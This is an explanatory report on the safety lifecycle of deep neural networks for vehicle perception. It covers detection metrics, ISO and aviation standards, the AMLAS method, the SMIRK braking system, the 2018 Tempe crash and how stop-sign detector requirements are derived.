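# The safety lifecycle of deep neural networks for perception: specification, data selection, training, evaluation and monitoring

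## How a perception network can cause harm

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, which might include boxes around pedestrians or the type and position of each road sign. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles brake and steer based on that description. The network learns to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post through training on data, not from rules written by engineers. An error that endangers people can therefore enter when a team specifies the network, collects the data, trains or tests the network, or once vehicles are on the road. These phases make up the network's safety lifecycle.

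### From pixels to boxes

A computer stores a camera image as a grid of numbers. In SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, each image is 752 by 480 pixels, or about 361,000 in all. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how SMIRK's detector processes these images. The detector belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which divides an image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it predicts boxes that may contain an object, each with a confidence score and a class such as "pedestrian". The software then removes duplicate boxes, leaving a short list with the position, size, class and score of each remaining box. The system ignores any box that scores below a confidence threshold set by the developers.

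The network computes the list from the image through layers of simple arithmetic. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable parameters, most of which are weights.

Supervised training sets the weights. It needs examples with the right answer attached: images x, each with a label y that lists the true boxes. A loss function L puts a number on the distance between the network's output f(x) and the label. Training software runs a small batch of images through the network, computes the loss, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Then comes the next batch. Over many thousands of such steps the average loss on the n training examples,

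(1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

falls. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights and build the network into the system.

Designers want a low loss on the images that the vehicle will meet later. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average loss on the training examples is a good stand-in for this only if those examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the later images. Such a sample is very difficult to get for anything as varied as road traffic, especially for rare events. The paper, by four researchers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, adds that training, rather than the designers, mostly determines which features of an image the network relies on, and that people can seldom interpret the result.

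### How testers score a detection

To count errors, a tester first has to decide when a predicted box matches a true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box has the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels and the joint area 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With the box 20 pixels off, it drops to 0.33. Testers fix a threshold, often 0.5. A predicted box that reaches it is a true positive and one that falls short is a false positive. A pedestrian for whom the network outputs no box is a miss, or false negative. (Many benchmarks also count a miss when the only box near the pedestrian falls short of the threshold; SMIRK's testers do not.)

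Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the network finds, TP/(TP + FN), where FN is the number it misses. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the network outputs 95 boxes, 90 of them correct and five around nothing, precision is about 95% and recall is 90%. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, because the network draws fewer boxes around nothing but misses more people. In an emergency braking system, a false positive can cause a violent stop on an empty road, and a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision. True negatives can't be meaningfully counted, because every empty patch of an image would be one, so testers often report the average number of false positives per image.

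None of these figures measures danger directly. In one sample image from Borg and colleagues, the predicted box is much smaller than the true one (IoU 0.3), and in another it is much larger (IoU 0.4). Both predictions count as false positives, but both boxes contain a person, and braking would be the right response if that person were on a collision course. The label in the first image is also doubtful, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian, below the visible arm, stretches the true box far beyond what anyone would draw by hand.

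### Why tracing requirements to code does not fit

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the most rigour. The team sets a safety goal for each hazard, derives requirements from each goal and refines them step by step until programmers can write code, checking each refinement against the one above it. An assessor can then trace a piece of code back to the hazard.

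*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the standard's process breaks down for learned components because it assumes a complete specification of what each component does. A learned component has a training set instead, which is always incomplete. Training also does not verify anything, since it fits the network to the examples whether or not they are good. Nobody has a list of conditions that all pedestrians and only pedestrians meet, and there is some psychological evidence that people also need examples, not just rules, to grasp such categories. If that is right, more diligence would not supply the missing specification, and its absence is the reason to use a learned component.

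Some practical techniques are lost as well. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard's first edition lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a learned component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a table of weights. Testers can still check boundary values or inject faults by changing weights at random. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, include source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing among the lost techniques. Coverage testing measures how much of a program the tests have executed. In a typical detector, a single image runs nearly all the code whatever the weights are, so full coverage is almost worthless as evidence.

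Some traceability remains, because "identify pedestrians" is a legitimate requirement that can be traced back to a hazard, and a team can write requirements for its data and check the data against them. Salay and colleagues recommended such data requirements, together with partial specifications, such as a filter that rejects any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. But the evidence now applies to the data and to one particular set of weights. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude that if a team validates a general-purpose network and then fine-tunes it for its own task, the earlier validation no longer counts, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the behaviour.

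### From a weakness to a hazard

ISO 26262 also leaves out hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers these hazards. It applies to systems, such as automated driving and emergency intervention, whose safety depends on a correct picture of the situation built from complex sensors and algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift in safety focus from the implementation to the data and tooling.

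Such hazards have to be judged within the system's operational design domain (ODD). SAE, the engineering society whose definition the car industry uses, defines this as the conditions in which designers intend a system to function, such as roads, weather, time of day and traffic. A system built for motorways is outside its ODD on a mountain pass. If the designers allowed for fog, it is inside the ODD even if they never recorded any images of it, and they are responsible for how the system handles it.

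SOTIF treats harm as the end of a causal chain, and Abrecht and colleagues add a link at the start of that chain for deep networks. In their example, a network encounters a stop sign of an unfamiliar design. The *safety concern*, which is the source of the weakness, is that the training data contained no similar signs. This causes a *functional insufficiency*, the weakness itself, which here is a failure to generalise to signs of this kind. It is present from the end of training, even though the hardware and code work as built. A *triggering condition* in the world, here the new sign at a junction, activates the weakness. The network then produces an *output insufficiency*, which is a wrong, missing or late output. In this case, it does not report a stop sign. If nothing else causes the system to brake, the vehicle drives into the junction, which is *hazardous behaviour*.

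The chain can end before it causes harm. The network may classify the new sign correctly, since unfamiliar inputs make errors more likely but not certain. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the vehicle still stops as it should. Whether an output insufficiency leads to harm depends on the situation and on how the error propagates through the rest of the system.

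Keeping the links separate is useful because different causes can produce the same wrong output. An adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker designs to mislead a network, can make a detector miss an ordinary stop sign. More training images of unusual signs would do little to prevent this, because the cause is brittleness, a large change in output without a change in the meaning of the scene. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns, and a team that knows only the wrong output cannot tell which of them it has to address.

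### The accident in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which was in control while an operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's records. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. "Other" means an unknown object.

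| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
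| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its changing labels for her caused errors in the software that predicted where objects would go. That software used an object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object several times, each time with no record of her sideways movement. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary.

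The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was none at this spot. It could still have predicted a crossing from observed movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it did not do reliably. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same inquiry, states that the design included no consideration of jaywalking pedestrians.

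Most of the SOTIF chain is easy to fill in. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The shifting classes and mistaken paths were output insufficiencies, and the hazardous behaviour was that the car kept driving at close to 45 mph (72 km/h) towards someone in the road. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. At least two components had functional insufficiencies, the classifier and the path prediction, and only the classifier is part of perception. The safety concern at the front of the chain is harder to name. A log of outputs is not enough to determine whether the training data held too few people with bicycles or something else was wrong, or even whether the classifier was a deep neural network. The triggering condition was not new to Uber, whose fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators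 had occasionally met people crossing between junctions and had been trained for it.

Perception was only part of the failure. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. After the delay the system still did not brake hard, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the system's first detection.

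Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its class changed and included other revisions. The company told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a case its engineers already knew very well.

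### SMIRK, a system small enough to inspect

SMIRK, a system that only brakes for pedestrians, has a public safety argument, code and data, whereas outsiders rarely see the safety argument for a commercial system. Borg and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies, built it to demonstrate a complete safety argument for a learned component. A radar detects objects ahead, and if one would collide with the car in less than four seconds at present speeds and directions, the software passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a small YOLO model called YOLOv5s. At 70 km/h, a person standing still would be about 78 metres away four seconds before a collision. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the image goes to an anomaly detector, an autoencoder that compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the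 image is unlike those in the training data, so the system rejects the detection. Simple rules then check whether the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air, and the car brakes only if the detection passes.

The ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings through open green country, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h and meets no other traffic. It encounters at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The accident in Tempe would have fallen outside this domain for several reasons. It happened at night on a city street with several lanes, the woman who was hit had a bicycle with her, and the car was going slightly faster than the domain allows.

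## The phases, and what can go wrong in each

Besides specifying a narrow domain for SMIRK, its developers had to decide which images to use, how to train the detector, which tests it should pass and what the car should do when an image looks unfamiliar. These decisions belong to the five phases of the lifecycle: specification, data selection, training, evaluation and monitoring. Each phase has an input, an output and a release condition, which is a test of whether the output is good enough to build on.

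### Inputs, outputs and release conditions

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, lays out these handovers in detail. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it using a camera-based stop-sign detector as an example.

Specification begins with descriptions of the vehicle and its ODD, and the safety requirements that engineers have derived from the hazards of the whole vehicle. One requirement in the example is that the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. From these inputs, the team writes ML safety requirements, which are measurable so that developers can test a network against them. Here they include a minimum score on test images, and the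 ranges of rain, fog, glare and sign damage over which the score must hold. Before anyone collects data, the team has to show that a network meeting the ML requirements would also meet the original ones. Domain experts can review the ML requirements, or engineers can simulate a vehicle whose detector meets them and observe the outcome.

In data selection, the team turns the ML safety requirements into data requirements and produces three data sets. Developers train on the development data and use the internal test data to choose among candidate models. They do not see the verification data until the check before release. The sets are ready when someone has validated them against the data requirements, which in AMLAS concern relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A log records how the team produced each set.

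Training uses the development and internal test data to produce a single network with frozen weights. The network must meet the requirements on the internal test data, but that is not enough for release, because a good score can hide a bad decision. Abrecht and colleagues also want developers to justify choices such as the loss function and the architecture, and to provide evidence about possible side effects.

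Evaluation starts with the frozen network and the verification data. It produces a result for every ML safety requirement, including the conditions in which the network fails. The team can release the network if it meets the requirements on data its developers never used, and if the vehicle still meets its own safety requirements with the network installed. AMLAS has a separate stage for the check in the vehicle. A network that passes on stored images can still fail there if the vehicle's camera produces different images or if the network outputs its bounding boxes too late.

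The inputs to monitoring are the installed network, its runtime monitors and a plan for collecting field data. During each trip, the monitors accept or reject individual results. Over months, the field data show whether the world or the sensors have changed. Monitoring can begin once the monitors work in the vehicle and must continue as long as vehicles are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), therefore provides for periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument.

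### Going back to an earlier phase

When a check fails, how far back the team goes depends on the cause. If the stop-sign detector fails on the verification data in certain conditions, Paterson and colleagues recommend that the team ask whether its robustness requirements need changing and then gather more data. If a candidate fails on the internal test data, changing the loss function may be enough. If nobody can obtain images of some condition in the ODD, the team can return to specification and exclude that condition, as long as the vehicle can recognise and avoid it.

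The longest loop back through the phases starts with a problem found on the road. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many detection data sets lack, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. A rider moves much faster than someone on foot, so software that expects walking speed will predict the wrong path. To correct this, the team needs to add a class to the specification, record and label new data, retrain the network and test it again. ISO/PAS 8800 groups re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment under one heading.

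### What separation buys and what it costs

The main benefit of having someone other than the developers look after the verification data is an independent check. Developers tend to keep adjusting a network until it reaches its target score. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, point out that if developers do this with the test data, they are optimising for those data, so the score overstates performance. Keeping the data separate lets the team enforce a rule against this.

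Separating the phases also makes failures easier to trace. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, a reviewer can check whether the specification mentions them, whether the development data contained any and whether the testers counted them separately. The specification, data and test records each have an owner. Abrecht and colleagues name system, machine-learning, data, verification and safety engineers among the people involved, and they sorted their safety concerns into categories partly to help the relevant teams address them.

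Verification needs its own set of labelled images, which are expensive and cannot be used for training. Once developers have studied the failures in that set and retrained the network, the set is no longer independent, so a careful team needs fresh verification data for each pass through the loop. The process also involves a lot of paperwork. The data stage of AMLAS alone produces eight items, including the three data sets, a report justifying the data requirements and an argument that the data are adequate.

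Handovers between phases can also introduce errors. A safety engineer may assume that "pedestrian" includes someone pushing a bicycle, while the labelling team puts that person in another class. Paterson and colleagues recommend that safety engineers and ML developers discuss the description of the system and its environment together, because a wrong assumption there would invalidate the safety argument. Strictly separating the phases would prevent these discussions, so the rule to enforce strictly is the one about access to the verification data.

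### How the scheme developed

Kurd, Kelly and Austin, at the University of York, proposed a safety lifecycle for neural networks in the 2000s, before deep networks became the usual tool for perception. They derived their safety criteria from an abstract top-level goal, and Willers and colleagues describe these criteria as purely functional. Other researchers later paid more attention to the specific weaknesses of machine learning.

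*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox organised around four phases: data preparation, training and validation, testing and generalisation, and operation. Each phase has its own tools, such as a measure of how many combinations of weather, light and road the data cover. A proprietary version helped to assess an Audi component for automated motorway driving. The toolbox has no specification phase. Specification is involved only in mathematical proofs about a network, which assume that engineers can state their knowledge of the domain formally.

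*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, also has four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. AMLAS, first published in 2021, kept these and added two before them, in which engineers decide what the component has to do in its vehicle and then translate that into ML safety requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers operation in much more detail. The data, training and testing stages have hardly changed since 2018, so most of the development has been in the stages before and after them.

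| Phase | nn-dependability-kit | AMLAS stage | ISO/PAS 8800 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | None | 1 Safety assurance scoping; 2 Requirements | 9 Derivation of AI safety requirements |
| Data selection | Data preparation | 3 Data management | 11 Data-related considerations |
| Training | Training and validation | 4 Model learning | 10 AI technologies, architectural and development measures |
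| Evaluation | Testing and generalisation | 5 Model verification | 12 Verification and validation; 13 Safety analysis |
| Monitoring | Operation | 6 Model deployment | 14 Measures during operation |

The correspondence is only approximate in places. Clause 10 also covers the architecture around the network, so a decision to add a runtime monitor belongs there even though the monitor runs in the last phase. Clause 10 comes before the clause on data, which makes sense when the choice of network determines what the labels must contain. The last AMLAS stage mainly checks whether the network still meets its requirements once it is in the vehicle, while clause 14 also covers collecting field data and judging new risks. Hazard analysis is missing from the ISO column because it is left to vehicle-level standards such as ISO 26262 and SOTIF.

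### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues sort their fourteen concerns by source: the open world, the data, the network, and analysis and evaluation. They do not assign the concerns to phases, so the last two columns of this table are an interpretation, and some entries could reasonably be different.

| Concern | What can go wrong | Enters in | Can be caught in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | No description lists everything that affects an image | Specification | Monitoring |
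| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | The data miss parts of the domain | Data selection | Data selection |
| Distribution shift over time | The world or the sensors change after data collection | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Test images closely resemble training images, or developers tune to the test | Data selection | Data selection |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels teach errors and distort test results | Data selection | Data selection |
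| Data biases | Over- or under-represented groups give the network unintended properties | Data selection | Evaluation |
| Domain mismatch | Development images come from a different camera, region or simulator | Data selection | Evaluation |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | A choice of loss, architecture or training data has a harmful side effect | Training | Evaluation |
| Uncertainty quantification | The network reports high confidence in wrong results | Training | Evaluation |
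| Brittleness | A change that leaves the meaning of the scene intact alters the output | Training | Evaluation |
| Incomprehensibility | Nobody can explain how the network arrived at an output | Training | Evaluation, in part |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The trained behaviour differs from what the designers wanted | Specification | Evaluation |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | An average score treats harmless and dangerous errors alike | Specification | Evaluation |
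| Unknown predictions for rare cases | The data hold too few rare situations to show how the network handles them | Data selection | Monitoring |

Evaluation has to catch eight of the fourteen, but it depends on good work in data selection. If images have leaked between the training and test sets, a network can score highly on scenes it has practically seen before. If labels are wrong, testers may count a correct detection as an error or an error as correct. The results may not show either fault, so the team has to look for both before testing starts. Tests can also miss domain mismatch. If someone installed SMIRK in a real car, for example, testing it on more simulated images would not reveal the mismatch.

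The most debatable entry is safety-agnostic evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues place it under analysis and evaluation, but a team can commit to an unsuitable measure when it writes the requirements. The stop-sign example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines precision, recall and box placement in one figure, so it could hide poor results on the nearest signs. Paterson and colleagues guard against that by asking the team to show that meeting the threshold also meets the original requirements, such as the one on signs within 80 metres.

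Testers can stage some rare situations, but monitoring is left to handle the others, which will first appear on the road, along with things that nobody thought to specify.

Willers and colleagues, also at Bosch, published the list in 2020 with nine entries, six of which remain. Abrecht and colleagues split the broadest entry, that the data are a poor approximation of the real world, into four: limited specifiability, insufficient coverage, data biases and domain mismatch. They also extended the entries on confidence and on metrics, and added two more, model building and misalignment, after feedback from engineers. The 2020 list had treated the training process as a black box. The entry on model building covers that process, because a loss function or an assumption behind artificially altered training images may itself need checking. They added misalignment to stress that system, safety and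 machine-learning engineers have to work on it together.

Dividing the concerns more finely is useful where their remedies differ. For example, a team can replace an unsuitable camera but cannot stop people from riding scooters. The number fourteen has no special significance, since some concerns overlap and other researchers divide the field differently. Some list inefficiency as a separate weakness, whereas Abrecht and colleagues treat late outputs as a property to evaluate.

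### Where the standards stand in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Two projects to revise it as a PAS ended without producing a revision, one of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on 16 March. On 7 October ISO instead registered two projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and a safety lifecycle for any AI technology. Later parts will cover particular methods, such as machine learning.

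Both projects have only just begun, so the 2024 text is still the one to use. It mainly covers machine learning in general, not the details of deep neural networks. Worked examples fill some of this gap. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to an object detector. In June 2026, ISO began a technical report on automotive use cases.

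Aviation is moving towards a similar lifecycle, with tighter limits on where learned components may be used. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the V-model, in which engineers work down from system requirements to code and then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA keeps this V for system design and verification, and adds a second V beneath it for the learned component's data management, training and continuous validation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, call the result a W-cycle in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

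EASA's rules are still at the proposal stage. The agency issued guidance for AI that assists or cooperates with people in March 2024 and proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency's responses were still pending. In June, EASA also released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

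The industry standard is late. SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. In late October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and supporting documents due in June 2027.

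The first issue will apply only to models that learn offline from labelled data and do not change afterwards. It will also exclude functions above level C on aviation's design assurance scale, which runs from A, the most demanding, to E. Levels A and B are for functions whose failure could kill people, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will not accept learned components at those levels for now. ISO/PAS 8800 has no such limit and applies to any vehicle function, including emergency braking for pedestrians, where a missed detection can be fatal.

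The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews neural networks case by case. Collins Aerospace, for example, submitted a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company documented the ODD, the training data and process, and the test results, so its submission covered most of the same phases even without a finished standard.

### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It has no separate perception network, so it may not produce bounding boxes around pedestrians that can be scored. Abrecht and colleagues leave such models out of their analysis because they involve additional learning methods and challenges.

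Specification is the phase most affected when a model doesn't output stop sign detections, because engineers can't apply a requirement such as detecting stop signs in 95% of frames. They can still require the vehicle to stop at the line, but that requirement applies to the whole vehicle. They can no longer follow the AMLAS step of assigning a smaller, testable part of it to one component.

Data selection carries over more easily, since the team still needs coverage of the ODD and separate data sets. If the model learns from recorded driving, the driver's actions replace labels, so a driver who rolls through a stop sign in effect mislabels the scene. Training fits the scheme as long as it is offline and supervised. AMLAS covers only that kind of training, which excludes a model that learns by trial and error in a simulator.

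In evaluation, stored images are a weaker check for a driving model, because its outputs change what its cameras see next. If the car drifts left, the next view comes from a position that no recording contains, so testers also need simulation or supervised driving. Some of the simplest monitoring checks are also unavailable. SMIRK can reject a pedestrian detected in mid-air because its detector reports a position, but a steering command doesn't include an object's position to check.

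Investigators would also have less evidence. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could distinguish classification errors from mistaken path predictions because Uber's system had recorded its classifications and predicted paths. An end-to-end model might leave only sensor data and commands. Developers can add outputs, such as boxes around pedestrians, for testers and monitors to check. But a correct box does not prove that the model took the pedestrian into account when it steered, since the two outputs may depend on different features of the image. The five phases still give a sensible order of work for an end-to-end model, but most of the requirements and tests have to apply to driving behaviour. Engineers therefore have to cover many more situations and will find it harder to trace a failure to its cause.

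## Specification: from a hazard to a measurable requirement

When a vehicle has a separate perception network, its engineers can specify what that network must achieve before collecting any images. They start from an event that could injure people, such as a car driving past a stop sign into a junction, and derive a number that a tester can check. Each step depends on assumptions about the vehicle and the road. A wrong assumption can persist through all the later phases, because the data, training and tests are all based on the requirements.

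### The order of work

AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle and derives safety requirements for the perception component, written without reference to machine learning. The team then turns these into ML safety requirements and validates them by expert review or simulation. They include performance requirements, which set the score a network must reach, and robustness requirements, which set the conditions in which the network must still reach that score.

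The hazard analysis usually covers accidents but not attacks. SMIRK's developers, for example, left security out because SOTIF excludes it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes a joint analysis for cars at SAE Level 3, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, or higher. Engineers describe the system once, list hazards and threats, rate the risks, and then set safety and security goals that they can compare. A joint analysis suits perception networks because glare and an adversarial patch can both make a detector miss the same stop sign.

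### Three requirements for a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues begin with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which a team might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They give no figures for this step, but if a team accepts one missed sign per 1,000 miles and expects the car to pass 200 signs in that distance, the acceptable probability is 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

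The camera records many frames of each sign, so the car can miss some and still stop. How many it can miss depends on the frame rate and on how the decision software combines the results. The team must also specify the distance at which detection has to work. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). With gentle braking of 2 m/s², 80 metres is enough to stop from about 64 km/h, with no allowance for delays. From 100 km/h the car would need more than 190 metres. To review a detection distance, one therefore needs to know the top speed and road surface the team assumed.

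From considerations like these, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability that the detector reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

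SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or prompt other drivers to overtake suddenly. SR3 guards against errors such as assigning a sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway.

The wording of a requirement needs as much care as its numbers. Hawkins, who wrote BSI's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, uses the same detector but rewrites SR2: where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. A developer could also read it as a ban on false detections with a confidence above 99%, which would permit any number of false detections at 98% confidence. Hawkins also co-wrote the AMLAS paper, so even people who know the example well can introduce this kind of ambiguity.

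### What a 5% miss rate allows

SR1 lets the detector miss a sign in 5% of frames. Suppose the car has five frames to recognise a sign, and drives on only if the detector misses it in all five. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the car would miss roughly one sign every 16 million miles.

If the misses are fully correlated, a sign missed in one frame is missed in all of them, so the probability of missing a sign entirely is 5%. The car would then miss ten signs per 1,000 miles, ten times what the team in the illustration would accept. A tester who pools all the frames would measure the same 95% detection rate whether or not the misses are correlated.

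Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but a faded sign stays faded throughout the approach. A requirement on single frames therefore needs a second requirement alongside it, on whole signs or sequences. In the illustration, the second requirement could be that the detector must report at least 99.5% of signs in time for the car to stop, however the misses are distributed.

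Engineers can also write such requirements in a formal language, so that software can check recordings against them. In an example from *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, an object classified as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7 must remain a cyclist with a confidence above 0.6 for the next five frames. A relaxed version also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. Whether the relaxation is safe depends on the software that receives the result. The Tempe car discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so switching between cyclist and pedestrian would have been harmful even if every bounding box had been in the right place.

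The same arithmetic applies to false detections. At ten frames per second, a rate of 1% per frame means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car can't brake for a single detection. If it waits for three detections in a row and the errors are independent, false alarms drop to about one in 28 hours of driving. Waiting would not help with an advertisement that shows a stop sign, because it could cause a false detection in every frame.

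### One score in place of three requirements

To make the three requirements testable, Paterson and colleagues translate them into two ML safety requirements. The mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90, and it must stay there over the following conditions:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
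| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The table makes the robustness requirement far more specific than "works in all weather", but a tester would still have questions. Someone has to define where medium rain ends and high rain begins. The six rows also allow 1,728 combinations, and the requirement does not settle whether 0.90 must hold in each combination, for each condition separately or on average over all of them. On the last reading, a detector could fail in dark fog and make up for it in sunshine. (Whether the data contain enough of each condition is a question for data selection.)

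To calculate average precision, a tester sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Mean average precision is the mean of these areas over all classes, so the two are equal here, where stop signs are the only class.

A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still violate SR1. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stop signs, all within 80 metres, and the detector finds 900 of them with no false boxes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so the average precision is 0.90 and the detector passes. But it has missed 10% of the signs, twice as many as SR1 allows, and all 100 missed signs could be within 20 metres of the car.

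It can also violate SR2. Suppose another detector finds 950 of the signs, all with confidence scores above 0.6, and draws 300 boxes around nothing, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The average precision is 0.95, because the false boxes come at the end of the sorted list, where they do not reduce the area. Average precision describes the detector over all confidence thresholds, but the car uses only one. If the developers set it at 0.25, all 300 false boxes reach the decision software.

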